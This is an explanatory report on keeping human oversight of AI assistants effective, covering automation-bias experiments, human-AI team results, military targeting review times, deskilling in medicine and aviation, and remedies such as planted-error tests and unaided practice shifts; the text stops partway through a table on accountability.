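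The harm from greater acceptance depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose explanations make operators ten percentage points more likely to accept any recommendation. If 90 of 100 recommendations are right, operators will accept nine more good ones and one more bad one. If the recommendations are warnings about a rare threat and only one in 100 is true, operators will accept about 99 more false warnings for every additional true one. Persuasive explanations are therefore most dangerous with rare threats, where a false alarm may send armed people towards a ship.

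The two groups of experiments tested different things, so their results are compatible. In the study with uncrewed vehicles, participants could compare the agent's reasons with information of their own. In many of the other experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as answering the question unaided, so people had little reason to do it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this idea directly in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Across five studies, 731 people solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. Explanations reduced reliance on its wrong answers when they made checking those answers much easier than solving the maze.

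Most of these participants were members of the public working on problems with no serious consequences, although Kahn and colleagues tested army cadets. Trained dispatchers may be harder to persuade, but may also be busier. The results are a reason for a centre to test each display with the people who will use it, including on cases where the assistant is wrong, before assuming that the explanations help.

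They also suggest that the reason on the 14:02 screen should be one the operator can check quickly. "Rapidly rising demand in the hot weather is putting Line A at serious risk" is easy to believe but takes several minutes to verify. "Line A was at 96% at 14:00, and four more points would reach the limit" is duller, but the operator can check it against the failure check in about ten seconds.

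## How often do people catch an assistant's errors?

An operator can check the reason on the 14:02 screen in ten seconds, but may not bother. Experimenters can measure how often people act on wrong advice because they know the right answer in advance. Operations centres rarely know it in advance, so the evidence from real centres is mostly about how much time reviewers had and how much harm followed.

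### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each from the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. In Russia and China they surveyed only city residents. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's.

1. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right.
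2. They then judged ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and some identifying features hidden. The last five were harder.
3. After each answer, most received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. A label described the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing and training. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. In about one round in nine, no advice came.
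4. Those who had received advice could keep their answer or change it.

People answered both before and after receiving the advice, so the researchers could separate those it misled from those who would have made the same mistake without it.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They changed it more often for a human than for an AI when the label described a well-tested adviser, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in training.

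The chance that people changed their answer after AI advice also varied with their background knowledge of AI. It was 20% for people with the least knowledge, 25% for those with a middling amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know.

This curve is weak evidence about errors because it counts changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong the same way. It also includes few people at its upper end, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a background scale from 0 to 1.

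### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer | 14% | 23% | All rounds with advice, from a human or an AI |
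| Changed their answer, in the comparison of types of advice | 6.5% | 11.6% | Not explained in the paper |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% | Easier rounds with AI advice, apparently whether right or wrong |
| Followed wrong AI advice, estimated by a statistical model | 8.3% | 18.2% | Easier rounds in which the AI advice was wrong |
| "Rejected" right AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% | Easier rounds with AI advice, apparently whether right or wrong |

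Neither group's switching rate measures mistakes, because both include changes for the better. The cadets switched about half as often as the public, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was labelled as well tested and in 4.6% when it was labelled as still in training. The label made almost no difference to the public, who switched in 11.7% and 11.4% of cases.

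Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets calibrate their trust well. Paying attention to testing is generally sensible, but in this experiment the researchers randomised whether the advice was right under both labels, so the label had no connection with accuracy. The cadets' response therefore also shows that a reassuring description can sway trained people, which is a reason to ask who wrote the description and what tests support it.

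The two figures for following wrong advice are compatible because the AI's advice was wrong in roughly half the rounds. Following wrong advice in 9.0% of all rounds therefore means following it in about 18% of the rounds where the advice was wrong. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

The 18% figure probably understates how easily the advice misled the public, because it includes people who had already chosen the wrong answer and so could not be misled. In practice, the public identified 52% of aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing between two answers, while the cadets identified 77%. If accuracy in the easier rounds was similar, wrong advice persuaded about one in three members of the public who had been right, and about one in ten such cadets. These estimates are rough, and time pressure may have lowered accuracy in both groups.

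The figures for rejecting correct advice need even more care, because Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. Someone who answered "enemy", received the correct advice "enemy" and kept that answer did not count as following the advice. Using this definition, they conclude that people in both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, and that cadets were as prone to algorithm aversion as anyone else.

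The published counts suggest that the "rejected" group includes people who agreed with the AI from the start. With 702 participants, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, about 1,560 rounds should have included AI advice. The paper analyses 1,592, so it seems to have kept the rounds in which the person and the AI already agreed. If so, the 45% figure does not measure aversion, and the experiment provides little evidence of how often people turned down a correction they needed.

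### Limits of the comparison

The participants were students doing a simple task, matching shapes on a screen, and no lives depended on their answers. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 completed the test, in return for bonus points worth 0.1% of the marks in a course. A controller or targeting analyst has many sources to compare, colleagues to ask and other work to do, any of which could make errors easier or harder to catch.

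The public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and chatbots became commonplace in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. That may be true of the task, but the experiment measured how people respond to advice from an AI, and attitudes to such advice could have changed a good deal in those three years.

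The cadets' better results may have causes other than training. The cadets were 72% male, compared with 43% of the public group, and all attended an American institution, while the public group came from nine countries. The cadets were enthusiastic about AI but doubted its accuracy more than the public did. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, whereas among the public, agreement exceeded disagreement by 27 percentage points.

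The cadets still made fewer errors after the researchers adjusted for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice scores, age and sex. None of these factors predicted errors by itself, so the result does not directly support the idea that teaching people about AI protects them from its mistakes. Something else about the cadets may have helped, such as military training or stronger motivation to answer correctly.

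The experiment also did not test omission errors, the half of automation bias in which people miss something because the software failed to flag it. Every participant had to judge every aircraft, so nobody could miss one for that reason.

The advice the cadets received was wrong half the time, which is probably the largest difference from real work. Errors that frequent keep people alert, as in the experiment with uncrewed vehicles. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator whose assistant errs once in 200 warnings may therefore catch a smaller share of its errors than the cadets did. A centre could test this by inserting known errors into exercises at a realistic rate and counting how many its staff notice.

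### Are two judges better than one?

Even a reviewer who catches many errors can make the results worse by also rejecting correct advice. If an assistant is right in 95 cases out of 100, a reviewer who catches three of the five errors but overrules four correct recommendations leaves six mistakes instead of five.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences in Hedges' g, which expresses them in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared.

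People with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as is usual in an operations centre.

The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. People and AI together outperformed either alone by 0.46 when people were better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

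One study in the collection used the same AI accuracy and the same type of screen for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In the hotel review task, people would have scored four points higher if they had always accepted the AI's answer. In the bird task, people corrected many of the AI's errors and benefited from its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to rely on the AI. The cadets fit this pattern as a group, though their individual practice scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice.

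Combining people and AI reduced performance in decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options. In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the average gain was 0.19, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. Results varied widely, so an average of −0.23 does not predict the result in any particular control room.

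These experiments ended before most operations centres had language-model assistants, and AI has since become better than people at many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, a human reviewer now lowers average accuracy in more jobs. Later experiments, such as the one by Kim and colleagues on language-model explanations, suggest that the underlying difficulty remains.

A reviewer can do more good than harm even while increasing the number of mistakes. For example, a reviewer who catches three of an assistant's five errors but wrongly rejects four correct recommendations leaves six mistakes instead of five. The review was still worthwhile if the three errors would have been strikes on schools and the four rejections only delayed an attack. A centre should therefore count both the errors its reviewers catch and the correct outputs they reject, and weight them by the harm involved.

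Another option is to give the person and the AI separate parts of the job in advance. Only three of the 106 experiments did this. Their average result was positive, at 0.22, but far too uncertain to prove a benefit. The idea is still worth testing. In the grid case, software could calculate the load on Line A while the operator telephones the substation to check a doubtful meter, so that neither repeats what the other does better.

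### How many minutes for each decision?

A person who could catch an error may not have time to look for it. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters on 2 March 2026 that American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran (transcript in Iran Watch, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, 2026). That is about one every 86 seconds. The pace then fell, and CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the total at more than 11,000 targets by 28 March, an average of about 380 a day.

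A simple formula turns such a pace into review time:

**minutes per decision = reviewers × minutes each reviewer works ÷ decisions**

The US military has not published how many people reviewed these targets. The next table uses invented staffing numbers and assumes that each reviewer spends eight hours (480 minutes) only on reviews.

| Reviewers (invented) | 1,000 decisions a day | 380 decisions a day |
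|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.6 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 50 | 24 minutes | 63 minutes |
| 100 | 48 minutes | 126 minutes |

If two people must check every target separately, each has half as long for each one. Peaks in workload also reduce the time. If 20 reviewers work in three shifts, about seven are on duty at once. If half of the day's 1,000 decisions arrive within three hours, those seven have about two and a half minutes for each decision, compared with a daily average of 9.6 minutes.

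The formula works only if the decisions are made in the same period as the strikes, and many of these were made earlier. Caine described the operation as the culmination of "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against this set of targets. If the same 20 hypothetical reviewers had spent 60 working days on 1,000 targets, they would have had 9.6 hours for each. A high rate of strikes therefore does not prove that the review was hasty.

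How much analysts can prepare in advance depends on the target. Defense One (2026) reports that the first day's list included headquarters, missile sites, ships and submarines. Analysts can study a headquarters for months, but somebody has to find a ship and confirm its identity shortly before the attack. Klare adds that Maven can use damage reports to produce new target lists within minutes. The shorter times in the table are more relevant to those targets, but the Pentagon has not said how many of the 11,000 were new.

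Extra time helps reviewers only if they use it to look at new evidence. In the case of the school in Minab, they might still have missed the mistake after another hour with the same database entry, but a few minutes of searching the web could have revealed it.

### Lavender and the 20 seconds

The best-known claim about review time comes from Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people as suspected militants. The report drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers, according to a follow-up in +972.

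The claim about time rests on one of these sources. Longreads (2024) quotes the source as saying that human staff often served only as a "rubber stamp", and that they would personally spend about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person Lavender had marked was male. At that speed, one person could review 1,440 targets in an eight-hour day.

What the reviewer checked may matter more than how long the check took. Fortune (2024) repeats the report's figure of 90% accuracy for Lavender, which would mean about 100 wrongly marked people in every 1,000. Checking that the target was male would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian who resembled a militant in the data, even if the reviewer spent ten minutes on it.

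Israel's military, the IDF, rejects this account. In a statement first published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and denies that it is a list of people eligible for attack. The IDF says an analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF wrote that its directives require analysts to carry out independent examinations.

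Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they attribute the way the army used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If commanders accept a 90% match, an analyst may follow the rules perfectly and still approve many wrong targets.

The IDF says its rules require independent examination, while the anonymous officer describes what staff did early in the war. Both accounts could be true if analysts didn't follow the rules. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary in Opinio Juris, also notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

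Fortune noted that the unnamed sources could not be verified, and the IDF's statement gives no review times. The army could settle much of the dispute by releasing even a summary of its review times and the share of marked people whom analysts rejected. Without those figures, 20 seconds is one insider's account of his own practice and cannot be treated as an average for the whole army.

### Somalia before and after Maven

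When nobody will publish review times, researchers can look at the harm instead. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for Airwars published on 18 November, compares American strikes in Somalia before and after Project Maven's image-recognition software arrived there in December 2017, a date taken from Katrina Manson's book. The figures below are from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises the version of the study in The Intercept.

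| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum death count more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. The average was 0.39 deaths per strike before Maven and 0.52 after. At the earlier rate, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for about 19.

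The rise from one strike in seven (about nine out of 64) to one in five (slightly over 30 out of 153) could easily be due to chance, because the numbers are so small.

Another possible explanation is a change in the rules for strikes. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians (The Intercept, 2020). Donald Bolduc, the retired general who led American special operations in Africa at the time, told the outlet that the burden of proof for targets "changed dramatically". The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military came to use more private contractors.

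The rule change falls inside the "before" period, so the study compares two years of mostly strict rules with two years of looser ones. Some increase in strikes and civilian deaths would be unsurprising even without Maven. Maven may also have made matters worse by finding more targets for commanders who now needed less proof. The totals don't show how much each factor contributed, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi acknowledges in the article that other factors contributed and that it is close to impossible to draw significant conclusions about AI's role.

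The Intercept's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is correct about the order of events, but readers could easily take it to mean that AI caused the rise. The study's more careful conclusion is that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. To test for an effect, researchers would need to know which strikes used the software and compare them with similar strikes made without it under the same rules.

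Shabibi also describes a case from Syria in which the software's role is clearer. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in October 2019, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two friends of a passenger named Barakat and blew off his right arm. Barakat later told NPR that the three were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

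If Barakat's account is true, the software was right that there was a vehicle, and a reviewer looking at the image would have found no error. The mistake was to conclude that the people in it were a threat. A centre that measures only whether its software labels objects correctly would record this detection as a success.

### The case that these systems reduce errors

Supporters of such software point to the errors people make without it, such as the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Software can check every target equally thoroughly. The IDF argues that its tools reduce the risk of errors by giving analysts more relevant and up-to-date information. A Palantir spokesperson, responding to Airwars and The Intercept, called Maven's technology critical to protecting civilians in war.

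This is plausible, since the software in the civilian Copenhagen trial recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did. But neither the IDF's statement nor Palantir's reply includes error rates with and without the software. According to Manson's book, as Bot Mutiny relays it, Maven's first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. Those figures don't necessarily apply to Somalia, where developers had collected the first training footage.

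Software that makes strikes more accurate can still lead to more deaths if it also lets a force make more strikes. For example, a force that makes 100 strikes with an error rate of 4% makes four wrongful strikes. If software halves the error rate but lets the force make 300 strikes, six will be wrongful. A supplier reporting errors per strike and a group recording casualties could then truthfully report opposite trends.

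How often people catch the software's errors depends partly on what commanders do with the time it saves. If it cuts the work of preparing a target from two hours to 30 minutes, the same staff can prepare four times as many targets, or prepare the same number and spend the 90 minutes saved on each one looking for reasons not to strike.

Militaries could test the claim on 500 old target files for sites whose true use is now known, including 50 civilian buildings that were once labelled as military. Some teams would review the files with the software and others without it, all with 30 minutes per file. If the teams with the software caught 40 of the 50 civilian buildings and the others caught 25, and the teams with the software didn't reject many more genuine military sites, that would be good evidence that the software helps. Repeating the test with two minutes per file would show how much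 of the advantage remains when people are rushed.

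## How do operators keep the ability to judge for themselves?

An operator can use the time an AI assistant saves to look for its mistakes, but only if the operator can recognise them. People learn to recognise mistakes largely by doing routine checks and calculations, which are the first jobs a centre gives to an assistant.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is about chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, began with designers who consider operators unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operators keep the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, and also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

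Operators who no longer run the plant will find it hard to judge for themselves. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for months may perform like an inexperienced one. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation. Their knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and people build that knowledge only by trying things and seeing the results.

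The operator also needs a picture of the plant's present state. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over at once has no time for that. Operators can't rely on constant watching instead, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

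Bainbridge saw a more serious irony in asking an operator to check that a computer is working properly when the company installed it because it does the job better than the operator. At best, the operator can judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable. At 14:02 nobody can redo the demand forecast by hand, but an operator who knows the grid can ask whether a seven-point rise in 22 minutes is plausible on a hot afternoon.

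She also noted that people who follow a computer's advice get no practice in working out an answer themselves. The first operators of automated plants had once run them by hand and still relied on those skills, which their successors would not have. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

### The endoscopists whose detection rate fell

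Bainbridge didn't measure how fast any of this happens. The best-known recent measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Four Polish centres introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. From then on, the examination date determined whether the AI was on. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI during two periods, roughly the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

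| | Before AI | After, AI off | After, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Doctor found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The unassisted rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The last column is a reason for caution, because even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had alone a few months earlier. This second difference was not statistically significant. It could mean that the AI made up for only part of a loss of skill, or that the patients had changed.

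Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more people from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many examinations. The new patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long each one spent looking. The fall was largest at the two centres with the highest earlier rates, and unusually high figures tend to drop back anyway. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible cause. Its search found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

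Even if the AI caused the fall, three months is a short time for doctors averaging almost 28 years' experience to lose an ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, focused and responsible when working without the AI. That might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

A later Norwegian trial fits this explanation. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, this was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, and after adjustment the rates before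 and after AI did not differ. The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it, but neither group showed a lasting gain or loss.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the loss may disappear once people stop using AI. Their own trial can't rule out a modest loss, because the statistical range for the experienced doctors runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

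An operations centre is more like the Polish clinics, since its assistant is normally on and operators have to manage without it when it fails.

### Flight decks and air traffic control

Evidence from aviation is closer to control-room work. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, 2014) describes a study in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the plane by hand was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science, a science news service, that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work", and that pilots' problems with this were the more worrying ones.

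The study tested a small group and can't show how well the same pilots would have done years earlier. But Casner cites research from 1971 in which pilots' cognitive skills deteriorated significantly after four months without practice.

Almost all of an operator's work is the kind that gave these pilots trouble. The only manual skills a grid operator needs are clicking and dialling, but the operator could gradually lose the sense of where the power flows and which line will take the load if another fails.

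Work on measuring skill decay in controllers is still at an early stage. *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling* (ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone) tried out ways of measuring it on five military air traffic controllers in a simulator. Five people are enough to test a method but too few to establish how often controllers need retraining.

### What security analysts asked a language model

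In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts typed into GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked in the security operations centre (SOC) of eSentire, a company that watches its clients' networks for intruders, and were free to ignore the assistant.

About 31% of the queries were about computer commands, and most of these asked what a command did. Another 22% asked for help with writing, and 11% were about code and scripts. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Of the 950 queries about commands, 3% asked for a verdict, and those came from seven analysts.

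Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts wanted evidence and kept the decision for themselves. They recommend that assistants show evidence by default during an investigation, without a label such as "malicious". The analyst then learns from the assistant what a command does, but still has to decide whether it belongs on that computer.

However, the 4% is weaker evidence of independent judgement than it looks. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so it often lacked the facts needed for a verdict, and the analysts may have known this. An explanation can also include a verdict that nobody requested. When analysts asked about commands, GPT-4 often inferred the purpose, pointed out suspicious behaviour and recommended what to do next. The researchers classified the questions but not the answers, so they can't say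 how often an analyst simply adopted the model's view.

The study also didn't measure whether the analysts' decisions were correct. All the analysts were volunteers at one company, and one of them sent about 600 of the queries. Apart from three interns, they had three to five years' experience, so they had started the job before GPT-4 existed. The study therefore leaves Bainbridge's question about the next generation open. A centre could begin to answer it by testing new analysts on unfamiliar commands, without the assistant, at the start and end of their first year.

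More recent interviews are consistent with the queries. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 people who work in security centres. Most valued language models for repetitive tasks such as reporting, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. Their main concern was over-reliance. But what people say in an interview may differ from what they do at the end of a night shift.

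Even reporting takes some judgement, because only someone who knows the incident will notice what a summary has left out. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), on an AI agent in a working security centre, cites a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a language model wrote alone often left out critical details or introduced errors. Those that analysts wrote with its help took less effort and read better.

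### Practising without the assistant

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply Bainbridge's idea to the usual remedies, such as training and procedures, which can also make a problem worse. The case for each remedy therefore depends mostly on indirect evidence.

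Centres can require operators to **requalify on a simulator** at set intervals, because a simulator is the only safe way to practise rare emergencies. Bainbridge thought that a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but that fast, accurate reactions need a realistic one. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Casner's results suggest that most of the training time should go to diagnosis. A grid operator could replay the afternoon of the 14:02 warning with the assistant switched off and one meter stuck, and have until 14:12 to decide what to do. If such skills can fade within four months, one session a year may not be enough.

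Bainbridge also suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift. With an AI assistant, the equivalent is **an hour with the assistant off**. After AI arrived at the Polish clinics, doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, yet their unassisted detection rate fell. If that fall was real, regular work without AI did not prevent it. That work may still have limited the fall, but there was no group using AI every day to compare against.

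An hour without the assistant also gives little practice with emergencies. Suppose an operator works five shifts a week with one such hour in each, and a serious problem arises once a week at a random time. The operator will face one unaided about every 34 weeks. These hours can maintain routine skills, but operators would still need a simulator to practise for emergencies. During the unaided hours, the assistant can keep running on the supervisor's screen so that the supervisor can step in if the operator misses something. The centre would also learn how much its operators detect alone.

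People can use these skills in a real failure only if enough of them are on duty. **Staffing for manual fallback** starts with the workload without the assistant. Before AI agents took over the first review at the Californian grid operator, teams spent about 40 hours on each day's outages, which is a day's work for five people. If a centre in this position kept only two, they could review 40% of the requests by hand, and someone would have to decide beforehand which ones could wait. Air traffic managers can reduce the number of flights when their software fails, but a grid operator can't ask a city to stop using electricity.

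More staff or practice will not help with failures that develop within seconds. Bainbridge thought these failures needed a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the system.

### Staying alert while it is on

**Planted errors** are wrong outputs that a centre inserts to test whether operators notice them. Bainbridge opposed artificially raising a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which people did worse with a computer's help because they still made every decision themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

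A simple calculation supports her. If an operator receives 96 warnings in a shift and one in 200 is wrong, the operator sees about one error every two shifts. Planting one more in every shift would triple that rate. It's therefore better to plant errors in exercises, or very rarely in live work, and to tell the operator immediately afterwards. A planted error must also have no way of reaching the outside world, since Hawaii's false missile alert began as a drill.

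Operators can also **record their own judgement first**. The operator would look at the 14:00 failure check and the current flows, then record whether Line A needs relief before 14:22. Only then would the software show its recommendation. This might take 30 seconds of an eight-minute check, and it gives the operator practice in judging that following advice does not. The centre would also find out whether the operator or the software tends to be right when they disagree. Earlier research cited by Singh and colleagues suggests that delaying an AI's output can reduce over-reliance, but may lead people to rely on it too little. The method is less useful for practising detection, because the operator has already been warned that something may be wrong.

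**Rotating tasks** addresses the half-hour limit on attention, but with each change operators lose track of some of what is happening. If they swap every 30 minutes and need 15 minutes to catch up, they spend half their time catching up. Having two operators swap tasks on the same part of the network, with one watching and the other planning tomorrow's outages, would be better than moving them between unrelated desks.

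### Building a job that people want to do

Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch it to manual. She called monitoring one of the worst kinds of job when it gives operators no chance to use or keep a skill. Such a job, she said, is very boring but carries a lot of responsibility.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) examines how people experience such a job. In four workshops, 12 psychologists and computer scientists with experience of grading oversaw an AI that marked student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing the results, but soon found this inefficient. Some felt useless, bored or tired. They felt better about the work when they looked for cases where they could make a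 difference, such as a student the AI was about to fail unfairly.

The participants then designed their own screens. Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with research on what makes work satisfying and arrived at twelve considerations. Overseers should have varied and meaningful work, understand both the AI and their own role, and see what their interventions achieve. They also need some choice over when and how they check, contact with colleagues and the people affected, a manageable workload, and tasks that are kept separate from the AI's. If the checking is dull, an employer can combine it with other work.

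In a control room, the operator who checks the assistant's warnings could also plan outages, discuss odd cases with the next shift, and learn the following day whether each decision was right. Bainbridge thought people need this feedback to build up knowledge.

Some of the participants' ideas would need changes. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer so that they wouldn't feel obliged to re-mark everything, but an operator still has to record a decision on every serious warning. One participant wanted to start with the AI's least confident answers. That is sensible as long as somebody also checks a random sample of the confident ones, because otherwise confident mistakes will go unnoticed.

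The study shows what 12 people aged 20 to 32 disliked and wanted. It did not measure whether the new designs helped anyone catch more errors, and the participants' task, marking tests, involved no emergencies.

### Which skills are worth keeping?

Some old skills are not worth maintaining. If software does a job better and is always available, operators could use the time they would spend practising the old way to learn how the software fails. Training with AI also doesn't have to produce weaker staff. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors.

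A centre can let a skill go if something other than the assistant can do the job when the assistant fails, and if nobody needs the skill to notice that the assistant is wrong. For the grid operator, that gives roughly this division:

| Skill | Keep it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating exact line loads by hand | No | Ordinary grid software does this without the assistant |
| Writing a routine report from scratch | Mostly no | Checking a draft is enough for someone who knows the events |
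| Estimating loads roughly | Yes | It takes seconds and exposes answers that are far off |
| Spotting an old or contradictory reading | Yes | The assistant may be using the same reading |
| Testing a move against other failures | Yes | The assistant's remedy may overload another line |
| Running the room without the assistant | Yes | The grid needs an operator until someone repairs the software |

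The first and third rows show the difference. If two parallel lines are each at 70% of their limit and one fails, nobody needs to calculate the exact load on the other by hand. But an operator who can add 70 and 70 will know at once that something is wrong if an assistant forecasts 60%.

To be accountable for a decision, an operator must also be able to explain it without relying on the assistant's conclusion. A supervisor can test this in a few minutes by picking a recommendation the operator has accepted and hiding the assistant's text. The supervisor then asks which readings supported the decision, what else the operator considered and what would have changed the decision. An operator who can't answer should practise similar cases on the simulator before approving any more of them alone.

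## Who answers for a decision made with an assistant's help?

Explaining a decision is only half of accountability. If the decision turns out badly, someone also has to bear the consequences, such as a reprimand, a compensation payment or a prison sentence. The operator is the easiest person to hold responsible, because the log shows their name and the time. But other people built the assistant, bought it, set the staffing levels and approved the action.

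### Four candidates for one blackout

Suppose that in the 14:02 case nobody had telephoned Substation 7, its old reading had hidden a change in the flows, and moving 200 megawatts had overloaded a third line and blacked out a district. Four parties might have to answer for the blackout.

| | What they controlled | What they could know | What can reach them |
|---|---|---|---|
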